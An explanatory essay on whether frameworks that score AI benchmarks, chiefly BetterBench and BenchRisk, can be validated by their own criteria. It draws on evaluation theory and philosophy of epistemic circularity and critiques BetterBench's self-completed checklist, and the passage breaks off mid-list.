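# Can a framework that scores AI benchmarks be validated by its own criteria?

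## Frameworks that score benchmarks, and the problem of checking one

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models or inform decisions about them. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Companies report benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and governments have started to rely on them. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) points out that the UK AI Safety Institute included several popular benchmarks in Inspect, its software for testing language models.

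A benchmark can mislead its users. Its questions may have leaked into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory. Its tasks may cover much less than its name suggests, or the gap between two models' scores may be noise. Several research groups have therefore published scoring frameworks, which are fixed sets of criteria or formulas for scoring a benchmark's quality. Evaluating an evaluation is called metaevaluation. The term covers both scoring a benchmark such as GSM8K with a framework and evaluating the framework itself by checking whether that score is right.

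Frameworks that score benchmarks have the same parts as benchmarks, so they need checking for the same reason. They test benchmarks instead of models, use criteria instead of test questions, and apply a rule that turns the answers into a number. Reuel and colleagues accept the description of their framework, BetterBench, as a benchmark for benchmarks. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, call theirs, BenchRisk, a "metaevaluation benchmark". An online catalogue entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk*, lists it as a benchmark with 26 subjects and seven items.

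A framework that scores benchmarks is hard to check because nobody has a list of the true quality of GSM8K and competing benchmarks to compare with its scores. A model's answer to a GSM8K problem is easier to check, since anyone can work through the problem and see whether the answer is right.

### How BetterBench scores a benchmark

Reuel and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, drew criteria from the literature on benchmarking in AI and in distant fields such as bioinformatics, transistor hardware and environmental quality. They also held unstructured interviews with more than 20 policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and researchers. They kept the criteria that a benchmark's developer controls and that both authors and interviewees endorsed.

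The filter removed practices whose value depends on context or that an outsider cannot easily verify, including resistance to gaming. It also removed problems that need more research, the most important of which is construct validity, or whether an instrument measures the property it claims to measure. A benchmark could therefore score well on the remaining criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Reuel and colleagues say that judging construct validity would take experts in each benchmark's field, and they offer their framework as minimum quality assurance.

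They sort the criteria by stages of a benchmark's life:

- Design: for instance, whether the developers define the capability under test and involve experts in the field.
- Implementation: whether the evaluation code is available, and whether a script exists that reproduces the published results.
- Documentation: whether the developers describe the benchmark's limitations and state its licence.
- Maintenance: whether users have a working channel for feedback.

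Retirement is a fifth stage, but it has no criteria, because nobody can assess how a benchmark still in use will be retired. Reuel and colleagues give the total as 46 criteria, but their plain-language brief, Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), gives 14 for design, 11 for implementation, 19 for documentation and 3 for maintenance, which makes 47. Their checklist for benchmark developers has 40 items, 12 of them on documentation.

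For each criterion, a benchmark receives 15 points if it fully meets the criterion, 10 if it partly does, 5 if its developers acknowledge the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. The guidelines define these levels for each criterion. For example, one design criterion is that a benchmark should include a human performance level, so that users can put a model's score in perspective. A benchmark receives 15 points if its developers report human performance and explain how they measured it, 10 if they report the figure without the explanation, and 5 if they only mention human performance in passing, with no figure. If no human could do the task, the rater enters "n/a", which excludes the criterion from the calculation.

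The rater then averages the points within each stage, giving every applicable criterion equal weight. The design average stands alone as the design score. The other three stages feed a usability score:

usability = (n₁ × implementation + n₂ × documentation + n₃ × maintenance) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here each n is the number of applicable criteria in that stage. The formula gives every applicable usability criterion equal weight, so the stage with the most criteria has the most influence. Suppose a benchmark averages 5 on ten implementation criteria, 10 on fifteen documentation criteria and 15 on three maintenance criteria. Its usability score is (50 + 150 + 45) ÷ 28, or 8.75. A plain average of the three stage scores would be 10, the level at which Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark reasonably good.

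Equal weighting is a substantive choice. Within documentation, for example, a licence notice counts as much as an account of the benchmark's limitations. Reuel and colleagues concede that criteria differ in how much they contribute to quality and how much work they take, and that a developer could collect points by meeting the easy ones. They reply that a benchmark improved in this way is still better than one that meets no criteria. This is a fair defence of the checklist but a weaker one of the ranking, because a benchmark with many easy points can finish above one whose developers repaired a single serious flaw.

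At least two authors rated each benchmark independently, then agreed on a final score. A third could have settled a deadlock, but none arose. They used only the developers' own papers, websites and code repositories. They scored 24 benchmarks, 16 for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots) and 8 for other AI systems. The average score was 10.7 for design and 8.7 for usability. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects and one of the most widely reported benchmarks of its time, had the lowest weighted average, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0.

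### How BenchRisk scores a benchmark

BetterBench and BenchRisk differ on what a benchmark is for. In BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues adopt an existing definition, in which a benchmark combines data with a metric and gives a research community a shared way to compare methods. In BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues also define a benchmark as data combined with a metric, but they think its purpose is to inform users' decisions. Their typical user wants to know whether a language model is safe to deploy for some purpose. Some problems that hardly trouble a researcher harm this user, such as a results page that only specialists can interpret.

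The method comes from risk management, specifically the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on information security. McGregor and colleagues collected 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it. They also listed 196 mitigations, which are practices that make those failures less likely or less severe. They applied the list to 26 benchmarks and grouped the results into five dimensions.

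| Dimension | What a good score is meant to indicate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The tasks cover the whole of what the benchmark claims to test |
| Intelligibility | Users can understand what the results mean |
| Consistency | Chance has little influence on the results |
| Correctness | The results are free of systematic error |
| Longevity | The benchmark stays reliable as time passes and developers adapt to it |

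The dimensions depend on one another. For example, training models on the test questions is a failure of longevity that also damages correctness.

BenchRisk defines risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A severity above 0.75 falls in the worst of four bands, for failures that could immediately and permanently destroy a benchmark's usefulness. Likelihood always starts at 1.0, on the pessimistic assumption that a failure will happen unless it is mitigated. A benchmark gets points for how much risk its mitigations remove.

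McGregor and colleagues work through an example with failure mode 46, in which developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. Unlimited runs let a developer adjust a model until it does well on this particular test. The severity is 0.8 and the likelihood is 1.0, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. Mitigation 67, which restricts evaluation on demand, lowers the likelihood to 0.3 without changing the severity. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark receives the difference of 0.56 points, which they round to 0.6. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gets these points because it has the restriction, while WinoGrande, a public test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, lacks it and gets none.

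A second example shows that different practices can reduce the same risk. In failure mode 25, which has a severity of 0.9, a developer builds the benchmark's own evaluator into the product and uses it to filter out answers that would lose marks. AILuminate receives 0.7 because MLCommons keeps the evaluator private. WinoGrande receives 0.8 because its evaluator only compares answers with a list, and an evaluator of that kind has no legitimate use in a product.

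When a benchmark has several mitigations against one failure mode, each one reduces the likelihood that remains after the earlier ones. Two mitigations that each halve the likelihood bring it down to 0.25. With a severity of 0.8, they take the risk from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. Adding points once, at the end, gives 0.6. Adding the total reduction so far after each mitigation gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which is more than the original risk. The framework therefore probably adds points once per failure mode. This also fits the rest of the paper, where failure mode 46 as a whole is worth 0.8 points and a score of 100 means that a benchmark has mitigated all known risk. It is still an inference, because both rules give the same result for the two printed examples, where each benchmark uses a single mitigation per failure mode.

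McGregor and colleagues convert the total for each dimension to a scale from 0 to 100. AILuminate scores 75 for longevity, 77 for correctness, 51 for comprehensiveness, 81 for consistency and 86 for intelligibility. They report both its mean, 74, and its minimum, 51, because a benchmark that fails badly in one dimension can mislead its users however well it does in the others. WinoGrande, for example, has a mean of 51 but a minimum of 4.

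These calculations start from people's judgements. McGregor and colleagues define likelihood as resting on "a subjective estimate", and experts also estimated the severities and the effect of each mitigation. No one derived the 0.8 by observing how often unlimited runs spoil a benchmark, or counted the cases in which a restriction prevented it. The figure of 0.56 has a second decimal place only because it is the result of a multiplication. Risk managers in other fields routinely use such estimates, which can help them decide what to fix first. A metaevaluation of BenchRisk would still have to examine these estimates, along with the list of failure modes and the ratings.

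### Scores that come from models' results

Both frameworks depend mainly on what developers have written about their benchmarks. Other frameworks, such as Benchmark² and the Benchmark Health Index, compute their scores from models' results, for instance from how clearly a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. These scores don't depend on how a rater reads documents, but someone still has to choose the formulas, and the software can go wrong without anyone noticing.

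*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five such faults in audits of benchmark validity, which can change or even reverse an audit's conclusion. One is the silent "no-op" perturbation, in which the auditor tries to alter the test questions to see whether scores change, but the code leaves the questions as they were. The unchanged scores then look like proof of robustness. In the paper's self-audit of five safety benchmarks on two models, none of the ten benchmark-model combinations counted as a confirmed result after a six-point check.

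### Four roles that one person can hold

Benchmark quality has no answer key, so the assessment of a framework depends heavily on who does the judging. Four jobs are involved: writing the criteria, rating benchmarks against them, making the benchmarks that are rated, and judging whether the framework is any good. Four separate groups might do these jobs in a large, well-funded field, but in AI benchmarking the groups overlap heavily, and each overlap can introduce its own kind of error even when everyone acts in good faith.

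People who rate with criteria they wrote fill gaps in the wording from memory, so the criteria seem clearer than they are, and someone else using them may arrive at different scores. The BetterBench and BenchRisk teams both revised their wording while they were rating. Three BetterBench authors began by scoring the same benchmark, then clarified the guidelines where their readings had differed. The BenchRisk reviewers sometimes reached agreement by rewriting the description of a failure mode or a mitigation. Such revisions improve a framework, but the team's later agreement partly reflects its members' involvement in making them.

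A different problem arises when the writer of the criteria has also made a benchmark. Practices that the writer considers sensible are likely to appear in both, so the benchmark scores well for resembling its maker's idea of a good benchmark. BenchRisk grew out of work on version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark, whose developers had kept a list of "issues" and "fixes". Five of BenchRisk's eleven authors, along with many other people, also wrote the paper that introduced that version. Its successor, AILuminate, came out of an effort to solve the problems on the list, and it has the highest mean score of all 26 benchmarks. It may deserve that score, since its developers did work on those problems and a benchmark that fixes real faults should score well. But the score would look much the same if the list merely recorded the concerns of one group of people.

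Benchmark makers who rate their own work (self-scoring) have an interest in a high score, but they also know things that no published document contains. A self-score that is higher than an outsider's may therefore also be more accurate, and the difference alone does not show whether bias or better knowledge produced it.

The remaining overlaps concern the judge of the framework. A judge who wrote the criteria will tend to look for the faults they had in mind when writing them, and probably won't think of a kind of defect that the criteria omit. Such an omission is a weakness in coverage, which is the share of the possible kinds of benchmark defect that a framework's criteria include. A judge who did the rating has a stake in the ratings, and may take results that match expectations as evidence that the framework works. A judge who made one of the scored benchmarks has a reason to find the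 framework sound if that benchmark did well and unsound if it did badly.

Both teams judged their frameworks by their own standards. Scoring a framework by its own criteria is self-application. It differs from self-scoring, in which a team scores its own benchmark. A team can do either without the other, and the risks are different. Self-scoring mostly raises a question about honesty and inside knowledge. Self-application also raises the question of whether criteria written for benchmarks can detect what is wrong with a framework.

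### Metaevaluation before AI

People who evaluate schools and social programmes had met this problem by 1969, when the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the term "meta-evaluation" in an article for *Educational Product Report*, a periodical that helped schools choose teaching materials. He was assessing a plan for evaluating such materials. He was concerned that a mistaken review would lead schools to buy poor materials, which would harm pupils, so the reviews needed reviewing too. Someone who uses a framework to choose a benchmark, and the benchmark to choose a language model, is in much the same position as those schools.

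Daniel Stufflebeam, an evaluation researcher at Western Michigan University, spent much of his career from the 1970s onwards turning the idea into a procedure. He distinguished metaevaluation that helps evaluators plan and run a study better from metaevaluation done afterwards so that others know how far to trust the result. He also chaired the committee that wrote the first edition of what became *The Program Evaluation Standards*, a widely used American code for evaluators.

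The third edition of the *Standards* (2011) has separate entries for internal and external metaevaluation and recommends both. In internal metaevaluation, evaluators apply the standards to their own design, procedures, information and outcomes. In external metaevaluation, people from outside the evaluation assess it, and the *Standards* call on sponsors, clients and evaluators to encourage this. Insiders are well placed to find and repair faults early, but readers who have no reason to trust the insiders' judgment need an outside check.

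When a framework scores a benchmark, whether the rating is internal or external evidence depends on which of the two is being evaluated. If a BenchRisk author who had no part in making GPQA rates it, the rating is external evidence about GPQA but internal evidence about BenchRisk. Having the same people rate more benchmarks does not make the evidence about BenchRisk external.

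## What a framework can learn by scoring itself

The case for self-application is short:

1. A scoring framework is a kind of benchmark.
2. The framework's criteria state what makes a benchmark good.
3. So a good framework should meet its own criteria.

Even if both premises hold, the argument shows only that a good framework will meet its own criteria. A framework could meet them and still be bad, just as a bridge can carry its own weight and still collapse under traffic. The argument is still appealing, because a team that tells others to report the uncertainty of their scores should explain why it publishes its own without any.

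Whether a framework is a benchmark depends on the definition. The definition that Reuel and colleagues adopted for BetterBench requires that a research community has taken up the benchmark, so a framework used only by its authors does not qualify yet. The definition that McGregor and colleagues use includes a framework as soon as someone relies on it to choose a benchmark. Under either definition, a framework differs from an AI benchmark in what it tests. A model produces new answers each time someone runs a benchmark on it, while a framework's raters mostly read documents. Criteria about prompts or evaluation code therefore apply to a framework only by analogy.

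The premise that the criteria state what makes a benchmark good is stronger than either team claims. Reuel and colleagues offer theirs as minimum quality assurance. McGregor and colleagues warn that their mitigations can make a benchmark less useful to science, since a test that researchers can download may speed up research more than a private one, and they don't want every benchmark to adopt the whole list. Their criteria describe what makes a benchmark good for someone who must decide whether to rely on a model. BenchRisk's users face a similar decision about benchmarks, so the criteria at least suit BenchRisk's purpose. A framework with criteria written for researchers could meet all of them and still be a poor guide for a company choosing a product.

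### Criteria that do not fit a framework

BetterBench has a criterion on human performance, and BenchRisk's mitigation 108 calls for a human baseline. But when a benchmark is being tested, no human can take its place, so there is no human score to report. Someone could propose a substitute, such as the score of a benchmark that experts consider excellent, but that would be a new criterion and would need its own justification.

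BenchRisk's mitigation 28, which rewards developers for keeping the evaluator or the correct answers private, is harder to apply to BenchRisk itself. The mitigation exists because a company that has the answers can give its model a high score without making it any better. A framework's closest equivalent to an answer key is its list of criteria and their points, but benchmark developers are meant to read that list. If a developer learns from BenchRisk that unlimited runs are a problem and restricts them, the score rises because the benchmark has improved. McGregor and colleagues publish all their materials, so on a literal reading BenchRisk fails mitigation 28, but keeping the list secret would prevent developers from using it to improve their benchmarks. Publication still carries some risk, since a developer can follow the wording of a criterion without fixing the problem behind it.

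A failure on criteria like these does not refute a framework. A self-assessment can leave them out, but then someone, usually the authors, has to decide which criteria do not apply. Suppose a team scores its framework on ten criteria using BetterBench's scale, which has a maximum of 15 points per criterion. The framework earns 15 on seven criteria and 0 on the other three, for an average of 10.5. If the team marks those three "n/a", the average rises to 15.

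BenchRisk's published formula has no "n/a" entry, and a benchmark may earn points for a failure mode that cannot sensibly arise, as WinoGrande did for failure mode 25. A team scoring BenchRisk by its own formula could gain points in the same way wherever a failure mode makes little sense for a framework. Readers can judge the team's decisions about these failure modes more easily if the team lists them, with reasons, before it calculates a score.

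Some criteria apply directly to the framework itself. For example, a framework needs uncertainty estimates as much as GSM8K does, because people use its scores to make decisions, and chance or disagreement among raters can shift those scores. A framework that fails such a criterion is inconsistent. Either it has a defect, or its authors think the criterion matters less than they claimed.

### Omissions that the self-assessment repeats

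Suppose a framework has no criterion about errors in a benchmark's answer key. Its raters will give high scores to benchmarks full of wrong answers. When the authors score their framework by the same criteria, no criterion will prompt them to check their own points table for errors, so they won't notice the problem.

BetterBench omits construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Even full marks on its own criteria would therefore not show whether BetterBench's scores measure the quality of benchmarks.

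A list of failure modes can include an item that prompts people to look beyond the list. BenchRisk has a catch-all failure mode for benchmarks whose production "failed to account for an idiosyncratic failure mode", and McGregor and colleagues count peer review as a mitigation because reviewers may notice what the developers overlooked. For BenchRisk itself, following this item would rightly lead McGregor and colleagues to seek outside review. But the points depend only on whether a review took place, so a careless one would earn them too. Reviewers who did find an omission would be using knowledge that the list did not contain. Even a perfect 100 on BenchRisk's scale covers only *known* risks, so methods for finding unknown ones have to draw on something other than the list.

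### How much a pass is worth

Authors often meet their own criteria for reasons unrelated to whether the criteria are right. People who value thorough documentation tend to write criteria about it and to document their own frameworks thoroughly. They also know the criteria while building the framework, so they can fix any shortfall before publication. For both reasons, a framework is likely to pass its own criteria even if its scores are worthless.

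Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much this matters. Call a framework sound if a higher score really does mean a better benchmark. The confidence that a framework is sound, once it has passed a test, is:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(pass | sound) × P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) × P(unsound)]

The probabilities in this example are invented, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader starts with a confidence of 0.5 that a framework is sound. A sound framework would pass its own criteria with probability 0.95, and an unsound one with probability 0.80. A pass then raises the reader's confidence only slightly, to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.40), or about 0.54. A failure lowers it to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.10), or 0.20. If a sound framework passed an independent test with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.2,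 a pass would raise the reader's confidence from 0.5 to 0.80.

| Test (invented numbers) | Chance of a pass if sound | Chance of a pass if unsound | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-application | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Independent test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A failure counts equally against the framework in both rows, because in each an unsound framework is four times as likely to fail as a sound one. The rows differ in how much a pass counts in the framework's favor and in how often failures occur. With these numbers, an undecided reader should expect a failure half the time from the independent test but only an eighth of the time from self-application.

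Even a failing result is weaker evidence against a framework if the criteria do not fit it. If such criteria fail enough sound frameworks to lower their pass rate, the first figure in the table, from 0.95 to 0.80, sound and unsound frameworks pass equally often. The reader's confidence then stays at 0.5 whatever the result.

A framework can pass its own criteria without being sound. If its only criterion is "is publicly documented", it passes itself with full marks once its authors publish it. It would also give full marks to a well-documented benchmark with an answer key that is half wrong. Any published framework with this criterion passes, so the pass is no evidence that the framework is sound. A framework can also fail itself even though its advice is sensible. Keeping test questions secret is sensible for some exams, but a framework whose only criterion is "keeps its test questions secret"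 fails itself once its authors publish that criterion.

Real frameworks have dozens of criteria, some of which take a lot of work to meet, but difficulty alone does not make a pass more informative. A criterion adds evidence of soundness only if unsound frameworks are less likely than sound ones to meet it. If the one-criterion framework also had forty demanding documentation requirements, meeting them all would show diligence, but a diligent team could do that as easily with an unsound framework as with a sound one.

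### Circular justification

Philosophers have long argued about whether a source of beliefs can be used to show its own reliability, usually with the human senses as their example. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that perception is reliable. The simplest way is to compile a track record by checking a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and finding that, say, 97% were true. But checking also takes perception. If one person reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another has to look outside to confirm it. A camera doesn't remove the problem, because someone must look at the photograph.

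The premises of the track record concern only birds, trees and people's beliefs about them, and "perception is reliable" is not one of them. Yet anyone who accepts those premises is already relying on perception in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, as distinct from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is itself one of the premises.

Alston argues that a track record can justify the belief that perception is reliable, provided that people can have justified beliefs about what they see without first justifying their trust in their eyes. He thinks they can, because if every perceptual belief needed a further justified belief about reliability, the two together would need another, and so on forever. For Alston, the argument's real limit is that it cannot rationally persuade anyone who doubts perception even in practice, because such a person has no reason to accept the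 premises.

Self-application has the same weakness. Someone who suspects that BenchRisk lists the wrong failure modes will not be reassured to hear that BenchRisk avoids them. Alston's more generous conclusion is hard to apply here. Seeing a tree plausibly gives a person reason to believe in the tree without any study of eyesight, but it is much less plausible that BenchRisk's mean score of 43 for GPQA gives readers reason to think GPQA unreliable if they have no reason to trust BenchRisk. Experts built the scale recently, using their own estimates, so its reliability needs support in a way that the reliability of eyesight perhaps does not.

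Perception is also what Alston calls a basic source, meaning that any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to rely on perception itself. A scoring framework is not basic, because people can learn about a benchmark's faults without one, for instance by working through the questions and comparing their answers with the key.

The argument that a framework is sound because it meets its own criteria may be logically circular, which is worse than being epistemically circular. It relies on the premise that those criteria state what makes a benchmark good. If that is all soundness means, the conclusion is one of the premises.

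*Tell Me You Love Me* (Titelbaum, 2010) retells an example of self-certification that Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has never checked whether it does. She sees that it reads "F" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After repeating this for many days, she infers from an unbroken run of successes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything except itself. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

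A rating team could do the same without noticing. It scores a benchmark, gets a low number, records that the benchmark is poor, and counts this as a case the framework got right. After 26 benchmarks, the team would count 26 successes whatever the scores were.

Vogel directed his example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen, who widened the argument in 2002, holds that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. Alston's defence of circular arguments depends on that possibility. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, discusses an example in which Cohen's son wants a red table but worries that the one they are looking at might be a white table under red lights. Cohen imagines answering that the table looks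 red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. The answer is useless because a white table under red lights would look red too. Likewise, if unsound frameworks usually pass their own criteria, a pass does little to rule out that a framework is unsound.

Titelbaum traces the fault in such reasoning to what he calls a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts without justification for a claim. She knows in advance that the inquiry will give her justification for the claim if it is true, and will not give her justification for the opposite. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification permits this, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss.

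He illustrates it with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester talks all evening about broken hearts. Even if every story is true, the king has learned nothing about the rumour, because his order guaranteed such stories whether or not it was true.

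Titelbaum's test depends on what the investigator knows beforehand. Someone who drills directly above an oil deposit will certainly strike oil, but the drilling is still a proper investigation because she doesn't know that when she starts. A self-assessment that ends in a pass can therefore still have value, but it is worthless if its authors knew beforehand that no result could count against their framework, as they would have with the "publicly documented" framework. Real self-assessments are usually less one-sided. McGregor and colleagues, for instance, expect BenchRisk to fall short on correctness. A team can make its self-assessment a fairer test by writing down in advance what would count as a failure and what it would change in response.

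Philosophers still disagree about how to rule out bootstrapping. Titelbaum cites an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory that rules it out leads to scepticism, which would leave even ordinary beliefs unjustified. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that accepting circular arguments has worse consequences than Alston thought. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) finds it deeply problematic to use a method to certify itself, but also asks why a legitimate method should not be able to do so. The dispute is hard to settle for perception because people have nothing to replace it with, whereas Roxanne could have used a dipstick instead of her fuel gauge.

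### Correcting a standard by using it

The history of the thermometer offers a defense of scoring a framework by its own criteria. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how investigators measured temperature before anyone had a trustworthy thermometer. They needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to mark a scale, but they needed a thermometer to find out whether water always boils at the same temperature.

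People first judged temperature by the sense of hot and cold. They accepted simple instruments without a numerical scale because the fluid in them generally rose when things felt warmer. They then came to trust those instruments over their own hands. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has just been in hot water, while an instrument gives the same reading in both cases. Numerical thermometers later corrected the simple instruments in turn. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they cannot fully justify and use it to build a better one, which can then correct the first.

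Scoring frameworks can develop in the same way. When McGregor and colleagues examined ARC-AGI-Private, the closed version of a set of abstract puzzles, BenchRisk already had a failure mode for unlimited runs. The competitions based on the benchmark limited runs, but they included about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and the benchmark's makers suspected that systems had become fitted to the test. In response, McGregor and colleagues drafted a new failure mode. They also set up a public procedure for proposing changes to BenchRisk, and a new version will follow when the maintainers accept them.

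Self-scoring can be one step in revising a framework. When a framework fails one of its own criteria, its authors have to change the framework, change the criterion or accept the inconsistency. If their scores lack uncertainty estimates, for example, they may add them, or they may find, when they try, that the criterion is too vague to follow and rewrite it for everyone. Either change could be an improvement. But authors can also turn a failure into a pass by weakening a sound criterion that they find inconvenient, and the new self-score will look the same as if they had made a real correction.

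Chang's history also shows that the corrections depended on having instruments whose readings could differ. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred air. He did not need to know the true temperature to make this choice. When a framework passes its own criteria, there is no such discrepancy to investigate. The thermometer is therefore a good precedent for learning from a failed self-assessment, but it offers little support for trusting a successful one.

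### Who evaluates the metaevaluation?

McGregor and colleagues call the evaluation of BenchRisk's own quality "meta-metaevaluation." Someone could evaluate that assessment too, and so on without end, so we could never trust any check if each one first had to be approved by another.

Alston examined the same regress for beliefs in general. He describes an ideal he calls full reflective justification, which a belief has only if someone has successfully argued for it, for every premise of that argument, and so on. He concludes that no belief can reach it. The chain of arguments either continues for ever or returns to something it was meant to support, and it returns quite soon because people have only a few kinds of sources for their beliefs. He compares this to tying things down with ropes. People can tie down any particular belief as securely as they like, but they cannot also tie down the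 rope they used, the rope that holds that one, and so on. Alston himself tried to assess our sources of belief without presupposing their reliability, by appealing to practical rationality, but Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that this attempt fails as well.

Alston does not draw a sceptical conclusion from this, because people can still examine any belief they have reason to question, though not all of them at once. Metaevaluation can work the same way. A check on a framework needs to catch errors that the earlier checks would probably miss. It can do that without coming from a final authority if its own errors have different causes from theirs.

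Titelbaum notes that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes a check independent. Roxanne's dipstick suggests a practical answer. She reads it with the same eyes as the gauge and could misread it. But a stuck gauge needle has no effect on the dipstick, so the two are unlikely to share the error she is checking for.

With the invented numbers from the independent test, a reader whose confidence starts at 0.5 reaches 0.80 after one pass. A pass on a second test with the same pass probabilities raises confidence to about 0.94 if that test errs for unrelated reasons. If it reproduces the first test's errors, confidence stays at 0.80. A repeated self-assessment by the same authors comes close to this last case. Outsiders who apply the criteria don't have the authors' interest in the result or their private understanding of the wording, but they still work from a list with the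 same omissions. An experimenter who damages a benchmark on purpose knows the fault is there without consulting the framework, but can only introduce the kinds of fault they thought of.

Alston discusses contextualism, a view he associates with Charles Peirce and John Dewey. On this view, every justification takes some beliefs for granted for the time being, and those beliefs need justifying only when someone has a particular reason to question them. Alston rejects parts of the theory, but it offers a workable rule for when to stop checking in metaevaluation. A critic who distrusts an experiment with damaged benchmarks should be able to name something that may have gone wrong, such as raters recognising the original benchmark and scoring it from memory. The next check would then be to repeat the experiment with a benchmark the raters have never seen.

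## Two frameworks that assessed themselves

Reuel and colleagues filled in BetterBench's checklist for BetterBench itself and printed all the answers. McGregor and colleagues predicted in one sentence how well BenchRisk would do by its own standards, then explained the one weakness they expected. Anka Reuel, BetterBench's first author, also co-wrote BenchRisk, so the two cases are not fully independent.

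### BetterBench's completed checklist

Reuel and colleagues validated BetterBench in several steps, the last of which was to apply it to itself. They had already shown the criteria to members of every group they had interviewed and revised them in response. They then verified that BetterBench "met all of our defined criteria, where applicable". The appendix containing the answers gives a more modest aim, to verify that the framework is usable and to give developers an example of a completed form. Completing the form shows that someone can answer the questions about a real case, but whether BetterBench met all the criteria depends on the answers.

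Each item on the checklist takes a yes, a no or an "n/a", with a written justification. The answers come out as follows:

| Stage | Items | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Implementation | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Documentation | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 0 | 12 |

BetterBench did not receive any "no" scores in its self-assessment, but its authors set aside 12 of the 40 items. Seven of those were in implementation, the stage where the 24 benchmarks they scored did worst, averaging 6.2 out of 15.

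Most of the exclusions are reasonable. Two of the excluded items cover whether a benchmark can test models that run on a company's servers or on the user's own computer, and BetterBench doesn't test models. Another two concern detecting whether a model has trained on the test questions. BetterBench also answered "n/a" on whether the evaluation data are accessible, because the documents it reviews belong to other people. It could have answered yes, since a framework's test questions are its criteria, and BetterBench publishes its criteria in full.

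Three other answers are harder to accept. The first is for the criterion that a benchmark can be scored without human judges, by a method its developers have validated. Reuel and colleagues answered "n/a", explaining that they rate benchmarks by hand because developers' papers, websites and code follow no standard structure. But their scoring guidelines give 0 points to a benchmark that relies entirely on human evaluation, because human judges are expensive, limit how many evaluations a team can carry out, and may introduce biases of their own. All of this is true of BetterBench, where at least two authors read the documents for every benchmark. The general rules allow "n/a" for a criterion that is not relevant, but this one is relevant and BetterBench doesn't meet it. Reuel and colleagues may well have had good reasons to use human raters, and they could have given those reasons beside a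 "no".

The second is the script that reproduces published results. The authors answered "n/a" and explained that they would release the code on publication, but that promise makes sense only if the criterion applies. They made similar promises about a requirements file, which lists the software a program needs, and a build status, which indicates whether the latest version of the code runs, but answered "yes" for both. They also marked the availability of evaluation code as "n/a" because human raters don't use code, yet answered "yes" to the items on code comments and documentation by pointing to their repository. These answers are compatible if the rating needed no code and the later statistical analysis did. But then a script for reproducing the analysis is clearly relevant. Reuel and colleagues also make missing scripts one of their main criticisms of other people's work. They found that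 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their results, and the average score on this criterion was 3.75.

The third answer is a "yes" to the question of whether the developers report statistical significance or uncertainty. BetterBench uses bootstrap resampling, which recalculates a figure many times on random redraws of the data, and finds no significant difference between the average scores of foundation-model benchmarks and the others. This analysis does not give a margin of error for any single benchmark, so a reader cannot tell how much MMLU's 5.5 or GPQA's 11.0 might change if other people did the rating. BetterBench calls individual scores deterministic, and its guidelines give full marks to developers who state that a benchmark is perfectly deterministic, so the "yes" is correct under the rules as written. But two raters have to agree on a BetterBench score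 before it is final, and another pair might agree on a different number.

How much do the disputed answers matter? The checklist has no points, but if every "yes" is worth 15 and every "n/a" drops out, BetterBench scores a perfect 15 for both design and usability. A stricter rater could make these changes:

- Automatic evaluation: 0 instead of "n/a".
- Replication script: 5 instead of "n/a", since the authors mention the issue but had not yet dealt with it.
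- Peer review: 5 instead of "n/a". The authors excluded this item because their paper was still under submission, but the guidelines give 5 points for exactly that.
- Requirements file and build status: 5 each instead of 15, because both were still promises.
- Normative assumptions: 0 instead of 15, because the authors answered "yes" and left the justification blank.

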